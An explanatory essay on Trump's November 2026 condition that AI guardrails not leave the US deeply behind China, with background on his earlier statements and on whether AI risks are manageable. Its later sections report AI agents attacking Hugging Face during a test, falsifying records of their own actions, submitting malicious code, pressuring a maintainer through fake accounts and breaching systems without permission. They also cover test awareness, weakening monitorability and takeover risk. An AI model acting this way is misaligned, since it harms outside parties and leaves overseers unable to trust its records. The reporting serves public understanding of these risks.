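# Trump's November 2026 position that AI guardrails must not put the United States behind China

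## What did Trump say about AI guardrails and China?

In November 2026 President Donald Trump said he would accept safeguards on artificial intelligence, or "guardrails", so long as they did not leave the United States far behind China. He was answering Ross Douthat, a correspondent for the CBS programme "60 Minutes", in an interview broadcast on 8 November. He spoke briefly and proposed no policy. His position still matters for any AI law Congress might write, because a federal bill needs either the president's signature or a two-thirds vote in both houses to override his veto.

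### The exchange

Douthat asked whether the country should accept the dangers of AI to stay ahead of China. He had expressed concern about AI two months earlier, closing the season premiere of "60 Minutes" by saying that "no story looms larger", as Gilmour (2026) reported in *Ross Douthat Delivers Dire AI Warning to Close Out 60 Minutes Debut*.

"I don't mind guardrails," Trump said, "but I don't want to put us in a deep second position." He also said that the risk was "not nearly as real as they talked" and that it "can be managed". Yildirim (2026) quotes these remarks in *Trump Claims His Administration Threatened to Jail AI Executive*, an article for the technology site Gizmodo.

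Reuters' *Trump says AI risks can be managed, signals openness to guardrails* (2026) paraphrases two other parts of Trump's answer. He was open to working with Democrats on safeguards, and he said that China had no such restrictions. Without a direct quotation, the claim about China is ambiguous. It could mean that China has no AI rules, which would be easy to check against Chinese law, or that China has no rules that hold back its leading developers, which would be much harder to refute.

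The Chinese newspaper Global Times (环球时报) also reported that Trump described the AI race as one between the United States and China, with no other rivals (*涉AI，特朗普最新表态* ["Trump's latest statement on AI"], 2026). This wording is translated back from Chinese, so only its general meaning is reliable.

Douthat's question assumed that the country would have to accept more danger in return for a better place in the race. Trump did not quite accept that premise. If the danger is small and manageable, the country risks little by racing, and there is not much for guardrails to prevent. If safety and speed do conflict, his condition puts speed first, at least when guardrails would slow the country a lot. The condition therefore depends on the claim that the danger is small and manageable. Someone who thought AI might kill a great many people could agree with everything Trump said about China and still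 prefer to finish second, even a distant second.

The "they" in "as they talked" seems to refer to the people who had raised the alarm that autumn. Yildirim traces the argument to September, when Evan Hubinger, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, wrote that employees there "earnestly" believed AI could kill all of humanity within a decade. Hubinger himself put the chance above 10%.

Trump told a story about how the government manages the risk. He said somebody had reported the head of "one of the big" AI companies to the administration for doing "something bad with AI". Officials asked the executive, "Do you like the color orange?", and told him to kiss his wife and children good night because he would be going to jail in the morning. Trump said the executive, who he thought had not acted maliciously, then "totally changed everything". IBTimes UK's *Trump Recounts Asking an AI Executive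 if He Liked Orange* (2026) pointed out that Trump gave no name, specific allegation or evidence.

The story is weak evidence that the risk is under control, but it suggests what Trump may mean by managing it. An official hears of a problem, threatens one person, and the problem goes away, without anyone applying a rule. This kind of control doesn't slow the rest of the industry, which may be why he sees so little tension between safety and the race. But it works only if someone notices the problem early enough and tells the government.

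### Guardrails, frontier models and superintelligence

In AI policy, people use "guardrails" for measures that have little in common. Testing rules make companies check models for dangerous abilities, such as skill at breaking into computer systems. Reporting rules make companies tell the government or the public about their safety plans and accidents. Security rules are meant to stop thieves and foreign spies from copying models. Limits on release keep a finished model from some or all customers, and limits on development stop a company from building the model at all.

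Guardrails differ greatly in how much they would slow the United States in a race with China. A company can file an accident report while its engineers keep working, but a limit on development stops their work. Security rules may even help the country that adopts them, because they make it harder for a rival to save time and money by stealing a model. Trump said "I don't mind guardrails" but did not say which kinds, so he could have meant only a duty to report accidents.

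Most proposals for such rules concern frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A model that qualifies this year may look ordinary the next. Anthropic released a frontier model, Claude Fable 5.2, in the week of the interview. The AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, reviewing that week's news in Mowshowitz (2026), *AI #194*, thought it was the best choice for the hardest and most complex tasks, but not obviously the best for everyday work.

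Researchers use "superintelligence" to mean AI far more capable than humans in nearly every field. No such system exists yet, and people disagree about how soon one might. Mowshowitz saw "a real chance" of superintelligence within a year, but told readers to also be ready for the possibility that life would still be mostly normal in 2029.

Trump ordered his government to call all AI "super intelligence", and on 8 October he posted that anyone who says "Artificial Intelligence" is "THE ENEMY!", according to Novaknown's *Trump Made Big Tech's 'Super Intelligence' Pitch Official* (2026). The White House's *ICYMI* (2026), a 19 November press release about a Fox News interview Trump gave in Shenzhen, China, lists "Super Intelligence" among his topics. When Trump talks about leading in super intelligence, he may only mean having better AI products than China, but a researcher may think he plans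 to build machines that outthink everybody.

### How far behind is "a deep second position"?

Taken literally, the condition is looser than it sounds. Trump objected to a "deep" second position, which in a two-country race means far behind China. He did not say that rules must keep the United States first, or that they must not disadvantage it at all.

If the best American models are *L* months ahead of the best Chinese ones and a safety rule delays the American models by *d* months, the new lead is *L* − *d*. The United States stays first as long as *d* is smaller than *L*, and falls only slightly behind if *d* is somewhat larger. The rule breaks Trump's condition when *d* − *L* exceeds some margin, which he did not specify. For example, a two-month testing period would reduce a six-month lead to four months. If the lead were only one month, the same testing period would put the United States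 one month behind, which few people would call deep.

One adjective in a spoken answer is weak evidence, and Trump may simply have meant that he does not want to lose. But Global Times kept the sense of "deep" in its Chinese version, which describes the United States falling behind China by a big stretch. Taking the word literally also fits what Trump had just said, that he did not mind guardrails. A president who refused to give up even a week of the lead would have to object to many of them.

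The sum also assumes that months are the right unit, but Trump did not say how to measure the race. One could compare the test scores of each country's best models, the number of chips each country can buy, how many people and companies worldwide use its models, or how its armed forces use them. These measures could rank the countries differently. A country might have the most capable model but lose customers to a cheaper one. A rule that delayed the release of new models would then hurt that country in the market but leave its research about where it was.

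Trump did not say who would decide when the line has been crossed. The companies know most about how much a rule hinders them, but they have an obvious reason to exaggerate. A government agency could make its own estimate, though it would have to forecast the effect before the rule began, or guess afterwards how fast the companies would have moved without it. If China caught up a year after Congress passed a testing law, the cause might be the law, better Chinese engineering, or a theft. Repealing the law would not bring the lead back if the cause was one of the other two.

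This vagueness gives Trump wide discretion over which bills to sign. He could sign a fairly demanding bill and correctly say that it leaves the country nowhere near a deep second position, or veto a mild one by arguing that it might put the country there.

Trump's condition concerns the United States' position relative to China, not the absolute speed of American progress. A limit that slowed both countries equally would meet the condition, however strict it was, because the gap between them would not change. Such a limit was plausible even at the time, as Trump was due to travel to China later that month, and on 20 November he said that he and the Chinese leader, Xi Jinping, had agreed to pursue joint guardrails.

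### Three days after the midterms

CBS recorded the interview on Friday 6 November, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *'Immigration policy too tough'* (2026). Trump's Republican Party had lost both houses of Congress in that Tuesday's midterm elections. It lost more than 40 seats in the House and at least seven in the Senate, according to CBS News' *10 takeaways from Trump's 60 Minutes interview* (2026). CBS News' *60 Minutes Transcript* (2026) reports that the party also lost statewide offices in conservative states such as Texas and Kansas, some of which Democrats had not held for decades.

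Trump's remark about working with Democrats is less of a concession than it might seem, because from January they will control which bills come to a vote, and he cannot get an AI law without them. Democrats cannot override his veto without a good number of Republicans. By setting his condition now, Trump is in effect telling them early what he might refuse to sign.

When Douthat asked Trump to explain the defeat, Trump first noted that he "was not on the ballot", then blamed the war with Iran and the price of petrol, among other things (CBS News, *Read the full transcript of Ross Douthat's interview with President Trump*, 2026). But AI had also been an issue for voters. Yildirim reports that voters in dozens of places passed local measures restricting data centres, the large buildings full of computers on which AI runs, and elected candidates, mostly Democrats, who had promised tighter control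 of the industry.

If Trump took this as a warning, he did not show it at first. On the day of the recording, *Routed Trump Delivers Bizarre Lecture to ‘Foolish’ Leaders* (Porter, 2026), a Daily Beast article, described him praising the "riches" that AI brings. In the interview, he called himself an "AI bull". The evidence that he changed his mind is mostly the timing.

Rivalry with China was in the news that weekend for another reason. According to Yildirim, on the day of the broadcast Jensen Huang, the head of the AI chip maker Nvidia, admitted to an affair with an executive whom the United States accuses of spying for Beijing. She was allegedly told to gather information on Nvidia's most advanced hardware and perhaps to persuade Huang to lobby for looser limits on chip sales to China. China denied the allegations.

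### The first readings

Xiao Qian, a deputy head of the institute for international AI governance at Tsinghua University in Beijing, connected the remark with the election. Xiao told Global Times the next day that it came after the midterms, at a time when Americans were opposing data centres and calling for stronger regulation of AI. Xiao said it remained to be seen whether concrete steps would follow at the federal level, and the vagueness of Trump's answer gives some support to that caution.

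Xiao also disputed the picture of China, saying it already has a fairly complete system of AI regulation, with dedicated rules for newer products such as AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own, and AI that imitates human personalities. Xiao argued that many American technology companies treat AI as a winner-take-all contest and say more regulation would slow innovation. Xiao thinks the competition could be healthy and need not be zero-sum. An academic at a leading Chinese university who talks to a Communist Party newspaper is hardly a neutral witness on Chinese regulation, but outsiders can check whether the rules exist.

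Western writers interpreted Trump's remarks differently. Yildirim took them to mean that Trump does not believe in strict guardrails, and devoted most of the article to the story about jail. Reuters led with his openness to guardrails. It noted that he had previously preferred to let technology companies police themselves, and concluded that he now seemed somewhat open to safeguards, "though it remains unclear at what level". Mowshowitz used the heading "Donald Trump Remains Open to AI Guardrails", where "remains" implies that his position had changed little. Yet in a 14 September post that Yildirim quotes, Trump had written that the only guardrail AI needs is a "STRONG AND SMART" president.

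## How did this differ from his earlier position?

Trump sounded milder in November than in mid-September, when he called warnings about AI a hoax and wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a capable president. Yet just a day before writing that, he had told reporters that "we could put guardrails". His administration had already spent more than a year and a half removing AI rules, arguing that they slowed companies down and endangered the country's lead.

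### From Biden's order to the AI Action Plan

In October 2023 President Joe Biden signed an executive order that required developers of the most powerful AI models to report to the government on the models' training, security and safety test results. Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, along with dozens of Biden's other orders. Three days later he signed a replacement, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence*. Its stated reasons were that existing policies held back innovation and that the country needed to keep its global lead, but it did not mention China. Trump also wanted AI to be free of "ideological bias".

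It did ask officials for a plan, which the White House published on 23 July 2025 as *Winning the Race*, usually called the AI Action Plan. The plan describes a race for global dominance in AI and argues that the country with the largest AI industry will set the world's standards and gain the economic and military benefits. It recommended cutting red tape, building data centres faster and exporting American AI to allies. In December 2025 Trump extended the effort to cut red tape to state AI laws.

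The plan also warned that the most powerful systems might soon help people carry out cyberattacks or make biological weapons, and recommended that a government centre test frontier models for such risks, with the developers' cooperation. It called for research into why models behave as they do, because developers often cannot explain a particular output. Official policy therefore accepted one kind of guardrail, testing, more than a year before the "60 Minutes" interview.

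### Coxon's warning and the call for a slowdown

By the summer of 2026, many of the people asking for restraint worked at AI companies. In July, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of controlling the pace of automated AI research. They were worried about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems. Progress might then accelerate beyond anyone's ability to understand or control the results. The signatories, who included OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wanted the option to slow down because companies and countries are under pressure not to do so alone, but they did not ask for an immediate slowdown.

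Trump's condition starts from the same observation the employees made, that a country that slows down alone may fall behind. They concluded that countries need a way to slow down together, while he concluded that the United States should not slow down much.

On the evening of 8 September, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from large amounts of text, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. "They are racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives," he wrote of the two companies. In *An Anthropic Researcher Quit Over AI Extinction Risk*, Hopkins (2026) reported that the post had 104 million views by the next day and that Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, had publicly agreed with Coxon.

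According to Kanchwala (2026) in *'It Could Kill Us All By The End Of The Decade'*, Coxon wanted the companies to coordinate and argued that decisions about safety should not stay inside them. He also brought up China himself on NBC's "Meet the Press" on 13 September, when he called for international coordination, "or else we risk running the same race with China".

The heads of the companies had responded the day before. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, set out a three-step framework for pacing development to allow more time to manage the risks. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the four biggest AI labs endorsed a slower pace within nine hours that Saturday. Romoser, McGraw and Ramkumar (2026) reported in *Trump Sees Race Against China as Key Issue on AI Regulation* that the other three leaders were Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of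 Google and Elon Musk of SpaceX. Endorsing a slower pace is easy for a company, and ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) warned a few days later that putting the agreement into practice would be harder.

Since January 2025, Trump's administration had defended light regulation as a way to free American companies to compete, but the people running those companies were now asking for slower AI development.

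### "Whoever wins AI wins"

At his golf resort in Doonbeg, Ireland, on 13 September, a reporter asked Trump whether the AI industry should slow down or be more regulated. Trump said that the United States was leading China and that "I want to keep it that way because whoever wins AI wins". He added, "We could put guardrails. We can do this and that." But he thought "very negative forces" were "bringing up things that won't happen", according to Reuters' *Trump says ‘very negative forces’ raising exaggerated concerns over AI* (2026).

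ABC News' *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026) noted that he did not say who the negative forces were or what rules he had in mind. It also reported his view that winning the race would itself help address the risks.

"We could put guardrails" is hardly an offer, and "this and that" does not suggest he had a particular rule in mind. Even so, some journalists already read him as open to safeguards. *Trump warns against slowing down AI* (Duster, 2026) added in its headline that he was "not against some guardrails", eight weeks before Reuters led its report on the CBS interview with the same openness.

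His earlier slogan, that whoever wins AI wins everything, was harsher than the November wording. Under that slogan, second place is a defeat even if the winner is only a week ahead. In November he objected only to a "deep" second position.

The White House AI adviser, David Sacks, also defended minimal regulation that weekend. According to Romoser and colleagues, Sacks and others in Silicon Valley said Coxon had coordinated with nonprofit groups that worry about existential risk and support government controls. Coxon said he had acted on his own. Trump may have had those groups in mind when he spoke of negative forces. Even if Sacks was right about Coxon, that would not explain why Amodei, Altman, Hassabis and Musk had all backed a slowdown.

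Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, came closest to what Trump would say in November. Two months before Trump's interview, while Republicans still controlled Congress, Johnson said he wanted "some guardrails, some safety measures" so that AI "doesn't run away". But he did not want the country to lose its edge over China, which he said would threaten national security. He told reporters that he had discussed the issue with Trump.

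### A president as the only guardrail

On 14 September Trump took a much harder line on Truth Social, his social media platform. He called the fears about AI a hoax and wrote that the only guardrail it needed was a "STRONG AND SMART" president, in the words Yildirim quotes. He also claimed that the government already had criminal and regulatory power over AI companies. The story he later told Douthat about the threatened executive fits this view that Congress doesn't need to add anything.

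Trump returned to the subject a week later, writing that the fear of AI was "more of a Hoax" than climate change, in a post that Raw Story's *Trump scoffs at AI apocalypse warnings and vows to hit the gas* (2026) quotes at length. He said the people who had once claimed that global warming would kill everyone in twelve years were now saying the same about AI. This is a poor argument. The warnings that had set off the debate that month came from AI researchers and chief executives, who are not known for making that claim about global warming. Even if they had made it, being wrong about one danger would not make them wrong about another.

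In the same post, Trump wrote, "We will be careful." He said the Department of Justice and other law enforcement bodies would "rein things in if we have to, but I will only encourage AI", two promises that seem hard to reconcile.

On 22 September he made the argument at the United Nations General Assembly. He spoke for 37 minutes, according to The Straits Times' *Trump at UN* (2026), and reached AI about half an hour in. Slashdot's *Trump Denounces Attempts to Control AI, Wants It Renamed 'Super Intelligence'* (2026) quotes him as saying that the United States "totally rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme" to control AI.

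Reports differed on how much he had ruled out. Kovac (2026), in *Trump rejects AI regulation, citing parallels with climate change in UN address*, reports that he rejected regulation in general, while AFP's *Trump renames artificial intelligence as 'super intelligence', rejects international regulation of AI* (2026) reports that he rejected international supervision. AFP's version fits the quoted sentence better, because Trump was refusing the kind of international effort that the 1,171 employees had asked for and did not mention American law. He may therefore see no conflict between that position and the joint guardrails he announced with Xi in November, since a deal between two presidents is not supervision by an international body.

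### The "morally binding" accord

A week after the speech, and a few days after meeting Xi, Trump signed a safety agreement himself. CBS News' *Trump and major AI executives sign "morally binding" voluntary controls* (2026) reported that the heads of the largest American AI companies joined him in signing the voluntary standards at a White House lunch on 29 September. The accord provides for internal and external reviews of the technology, according to AP's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026).

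After the lunch, a reporter asked Trump whether the accord was binding in any way, and he replied, "I think it's morally binding, yeah," according to Roll Call's transcript, *Press Gaggle* (2026). Political Wire's *Trump Announces Vague ‘Morally Binding’ AI Deal* (2026) quotes him also calling the accord "almost like a constitution" and "a form of protection". Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

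Trump had written that AI needed no guardrail other than a strong and smart president. Fifteen days later, he was presenting a voluntary accord as an achievement. The accord is a weak guardrail, but it goes further than relying on the president alone, and the country would not have needed that protection if the fears had really been a hoax.

In the transcript, Trump also avoids discussing particular dangers. When a reporter asked who should be held accountable if an AI agent commits a crime such as hacking, he replied, "It's not AI, it's SI," referring to the new official name, super intelligence. Asked by another reporter what a bad actor could do with the technology, he talked about the medical benefits a good actor could achieve.

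He signed the order changing the name that same day, according to The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). His October post calling people who still said "artificial intelligence" the enemy continued this campaign. Stanciuc (2026) pointed out in *President Donald Trump says anyone using the term ‘artificial intelligence’* that the order binds only government agencies. Changing the name also did not regulate the technology.

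### September and November compared

| Question | September 2026 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Are the risks real? | No. The fears are a "Hoax" about "things that won't happen". | Somewhat. They are "not nearly as real as they talked", and they can be managed. |
| Are rules needed? | "We could put guardrails" (13 September), but none beyond a capable president (14 September). | He doesn't mind guardrails that avoid "a deep second position". |
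| Who should make them? | The companies, through a voluntary accord. Law enforcement can step in. | He is open to working with Democrats, which could mean a law. |
| What does China do? | It trails the United States, and he means to keep it there. | It has no such restrictions. |

Trump moved from denying the risks to playing them down. A danger that is "not nearly as real" as people say may still be partly real and so need managing, unlike a hoax. But he gave no sign of sharing the researchers' fears, and he could have said much the same in September about the cyberattacks mentioned in his own Action Plan.

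The largest change was his willingness to work with Democrats. In September he had relied on the companies' promises and on powers he already held, neither of which needed a vote in Congress. Working with Democrats suggests legislation, but he could hold talks for two years without signing a bill.

His argument about China also changed. In September he stressed how much the winner would gain, which would be a reason to race even if Beijing regulated its companies strictly. In November he added that China had no such restrictions. This strengthens the case against American rules, because rules are most likely to make a country lose its lead when its rival has none.

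Otherwise his position stayed the same. He still judged rules by their effect on the American lead, and he still treated China as the main rival. He also named no rule that he would accept as law, whether in Ireland, in the September posts quoted here or, as far as the published accounts show, in the interview. The reviews in the September accord come closest, but they are voluntary.

### Why did he soften?

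The election explains Trump's remark about Democrats better than it explains his remark about guardrails. He spoke to CBS three days after his party lost both houses of Congress. In September he had little need of Democrats, though Kevin Hassett, the director of his National Economic Council, did say that he wanted to hear from members of Congress who were worried about AI. But Trump had already allowed for guardrails on 13 September, seven weeks before the election, so his November remark does not suggest that the defeat changed his mind about them.

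Public opinion may also have moved Trump, but he had long resisted it, and he seems to have shifted only after it lost him an election. AI was already a major election issue in September, according to the ABC News report from Ireland, because people in both parties were alarmed about data centres' effects on farmland, water supplies and electricity bills. Trump kept supporting data centres while candidates from both parties distanced themselves from them. Former President Barack Obama was urging Democrats to campaign on AI with a plan for safety, children and jobs.

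It is also unclear what those voters wanted. Someone who objects to a data centre because of the electricity bill has not asked for safety tests on frontier models, which would not lower the bill. A survey that Gallup ran in 2025 with the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank, gives better evidence about rules. It found that 80% of American adults wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly as a result, while only 9% preferred speed. The survey came well before Coxon's warning, and falling behind China is worse than going more slowly. But with this much support for rules, a politician risks very little by saying that he doesn't mind guardrails.

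A third explanation is that Trump often says both things. Between 13 and 29 September he said guardrails were possible, then that AI needed none except himself, then that prosecutors would restrain it while he only encouraged it, and then that a voluntary accord was almost a constitution. His position moved about as far in those sixteen days as it did between September and November. If so, one answer in a television interview is weak evidence of what he would sign.

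A more charitable reading is that Trump opposes a slowdown but can accept lighter rules. When the reporter in Ireland asked about slowing the industry, the day after its leaders had proposed doing so, Trump rejected the idea but left room for guardrails. The accord and the November interview also fit this reading, but the post of 14 September does not unless he was exaggerating, which would be in character.

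These last two explanations lead to different advice for Congress. If Trump merely says both things, the wording of a bill may matter less than his mood when it reaches him. If he objects mainly to a slowdown, he might sign a bill that requires testing or accident reports and veto one that limits development. The September accord slightly favours the second explanation, because he signed it. But it required very little of the companies, and he has not yet had to decide on a more demanding rule.

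## Are the risks of AI manageable?

Trump said the risk from AI "can be managed", and his condition depends on that claim. To manage a risk, someone must notice the danger before it does serious harm, someone must have the authority and technical means to step in, and the intervention must work.

"Can be managed" is a weaker claim than "is managed". If a risk can be managed only with rules that the United States does not have yet, Trump is right that it is manageable, but that is a reason to adopt those rules.

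The answer also depends on the risk. People may use AI to do harm, AI systems may act against their instructions, and AI may improve too fast for anyone to oversee it.

### Misuse

Cyberattacks are a good test case, because a model that can help software owners find flaws can also help criminals find them. Anthropic handles this by offering one model in two versions. Anyone can use Fable 5.2, which has safeguards against hacking and biological misuse. Organisations doing useful work in those fields can apply for Mythos 5.2, which has looser safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026).

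Such safeguards seem to be improving. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 with a report on the model's tests, the *System Card* (2026). The company reported no evidence of a "critical-severity jailbreak", meaning a very serious way round the safeguards. It also saw no sign that the model could develop new kinds of attack.

Anthropic was assessing its own work there, but outside testers have seen progress too. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, needed only minutes to find a general way round one model's safety rules, but several hours with the next generation of models, according to a British government announcement from December 2025, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. Every system AISI tested was still vulnerable to some kind of bypass.

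A company that runs a model on its own computers can watch for suspicious requests and close accounts. Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, so its developer can't see what people do with it or take it back. AISI found that two recent Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, were about as good at hacking as closed models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025 the gap was six to ten months. American safeguards therefore delay unrestricted access to a given level of hacking skill by about half a year, and that delay has been shrinking.

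Half a year is still useful, because defenders can use the better model to find and fix flaws first. Since September, Anthropic has let all Fable users search source code for vulnerabilities, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. But a fix protects only the people who install it, and many organisations run old software that nobody updates.

### AI systems that act against instructions

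In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well AI agents could hack. It meant to isolate the agents from one another, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages. About 700 then joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, investigated the agents' behaviour. They concluded in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the test was scored, rather than to steal the answers.

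A mistake in the test had given many of the agents impossible tasks, and they were looking for a way to cheat. They recognised that the attack went beyond their task but joined it anyway. Some also falsified small parts of the records of their own actions, which is worrying because people rely on those records to detect trouble.

The attack began on 11 July and wound down the next day, when many of the agents' runs ended. The investigators did not know why so many ended at once, so it is hard to credit anyone with stopping them. Agents later compromised some of OpenAI's infrastructure as well, but Wijk and colleagues did not investigate that episode.

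Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 also took actions outside the limits of a hacking test at AISI in nine of 43 runs, affecting real people and organisations, according to the company's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). AISI (2026) reported that, in the most severe case, the model submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. AISI found that no real-world harm resulted.

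Companies do not always notice such behaviour quickly. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models got into other organisations' systems without permission. The models' instructions said they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the real internet. One case happened in January 2026, but Anthropic found it only in August because its first search had missed some records.

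In October Anthropic disclosed further unintended model actions, which it considered much less serious. Some involved American government websites, and the company had briefed the White House, according to Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). Trump's staff therefore knew of such behaviour about a month before he played down the risk on CBS, though he may not have known himself.

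Some of the evidence supports Trump, though. The Claude models in the hacking tests ran without the cyber safeguards that Anthropic puts on its public models. After finding the January case, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as bad. AISI paused its riskiest hacking tests, tightened internet access and added real-time monitoring. It was ready to resume most of its testing by the start of October, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

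### How much does a "low" rating mean?

Anthropic rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in Mythos 5.2 as "low". Misalignment means that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, tentatively agreed with the rating. The rating was "very low" until August, when Anthropic raised it because the hacking incidents had made the company less certain.

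The headings of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August and covering earlier models, outline the argument for a "low" rating. Anthropic considered it "very unlikely" that its models had severe, pervasive, undetected misalignment. If they did, it thought its other protections were "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe. The rating therefore depends mostly on the models being well behaved, and much less on Anthropic's ability to stop them if they are not.

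Much of the evidence that AI models behave well comes from tests, and models increasingly detect when they are being tested. This makes the evidence less reliable if they behave differently when they detect a test.

It is not clear that Mythos 5.2 does. Anthropic looked inside the model and found signs that awareness of a test had shaped one of its choices in 43% of the transcripts from an automated audit, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5. LessWrong user cheema (2026) objected in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that the company gave little or no estimate of how this changed the model's behaviour. Without one, nobody outside Anthropic can tell how far to discount the good results.

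A model that recognises a test may still behave badly. OpenAI's agents knew they were being scored and attacked Hugging Face to find out how the scoring worked.

Companies can also use one AI model to monitor another's actions and written reasoning. But this is getting harder, as AISI warned in December in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). In the technical paper behind that post, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found that many of the properties that make models easy to monitor are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

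### Progress too fast for oversight

Testing and monitoring take time, and AI may be reducing the time available. From August to October 2026, a small METR team worked at Anthropic to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's research. They interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on test scores, computing power and staff numbers. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published three days before Trump's interview was broadcast, estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before.

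The published estimate uses an index that combines models' scores on many tests into one number. METR compared how fast Anthropic's models had improved on the index since October 2025 with how fast they had improved between March 2024 and October 2025. The recent rate was 1.9 times the earlier one (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

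The estimate is shaky. As Lorica (2026) pointed out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the scores, and falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. The index mostly measures tasks with clear answers, so progress on messier work may be slower. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that it could help competitors, so readers have to take a good deal on trust.

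The cause is harder to establish than the speed. METR was confident that faster growth in the computing power used to train models did not explain the change. It guessed that AI assistance accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration. Tadepalli (2026) argued in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* that the share is below half. Researchers need computing power to test their ideas, and a company whose researchers work faster has good reason to buy more of it. If Tadepalli is right, the acceleration is just as large, but a government could restrain it by limiting the computing power used for research.

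Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calculated what doubling the pace of progress would require. Cotra did not work on the study or see the redacted evidence. If half of past progress came from more computing power and half from better methods, and computing power keeps growing at its old rate, methods must improve three times as fast to double the total, because 1 + 3 is twice 1 + 1. Cotra used a range of two to three times.

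Better methods, in turn, need both researchers' work and experiments. In Cotra's simple model,

progress in methods ∝ √(research work × computing power for experiments).

If computing power for experiments does not grow faster too, research work must rise by the square of the desired increase, or four to nine times. Cotra raised this estimate to about ten times, because researchers use up the easiest ideas first. That is close to the twelvefold speed-up that Anthropic's staff informally report. Tadepalli's objection applies here too, since extra computing power for experiments would reduce the research work needed.

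Cotra wrote that if the acceleration feeds on itself, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. Mowshowitz reported that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano now sees a "material risk of AI takeover in the next 6-12 months". Mowshowitz himself takes the danger seriously but thinks people have changed their forecasts too much in response to METR's study.

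Some experts underestimated how much AI would speed up progress. Greenblatt, one of the Hugging Face investigators, had expected a speed-up of only 15% to 30% this year, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. (RSI is recursive self-improvement.) A regulator who had planned around that forecast would already be behind.

Anthropic has a warning threshold for this risk. According to Cotra, the company crosses it when progress is twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause. In August, Anthropic said it had not reached the threshold but was less confident of this than before, because its most concrete tests had become too easy to measure further gains, Benzinga (2026) reported. In early November, the company said in a filing for its planned share sale that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

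METR thinks the warning may be late. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of 15 July was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. Mowshowitz also disputed Anthropic's decision that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed it. Anthropic makes this decision itself, although it has an obvious interest in the answer.

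It is also unclear who would act on a warning. In June Anthropic said it would slow down or pause only if rival companies verifiably did the same, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic says Claude now writes more than 80 percent*. The heads of the main companies endorsed a slower pace in September, but METR's team, which was at Anthropic until late October, still found progress running at about double speed.

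### Do existing safeguards suffice?

There is a reasonable case for Trump's view. Companies restrict their most dangerous models and have an interest in avoiding scandals. Hacking is already a crime, and California is suing OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack without waiting for Congress. None of the incidents described here caused a catastrophe, and after each one people investigated and tightened controls. Aviation became safe in much the same way, by learning from crashes.

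But learning from accidents works best when each one is survivable and the technology changes slowly enough for the lessons to still apply. AISI and Anthropic published their explanations of Mythos 5's behaviour on 23 October, about three months after the incident, and by then Anthropic had released Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5. AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) warned that progress had outpaced several of the practices used to oversee AI, and that risks were now emerging during development. Testing a model just before release is too late to address risks that emerge while it is being developed.

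The July incidents were also easy to survive for reasons that may not last. OpenAI's agents were aiming for a good score and stopped when their runs ended. A more capable system with a larger aim could do more damage before anyone noticed, and might be better at hiding it. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Cotra called the attack a major warning shot that "might be the last one we get." That may be too gloomy, but containing an attack afterwards does not show that anyone could have controlled a stronger attacker. The law has the same weakness, because a court can make OpenAI pay for damage only after it has happened.

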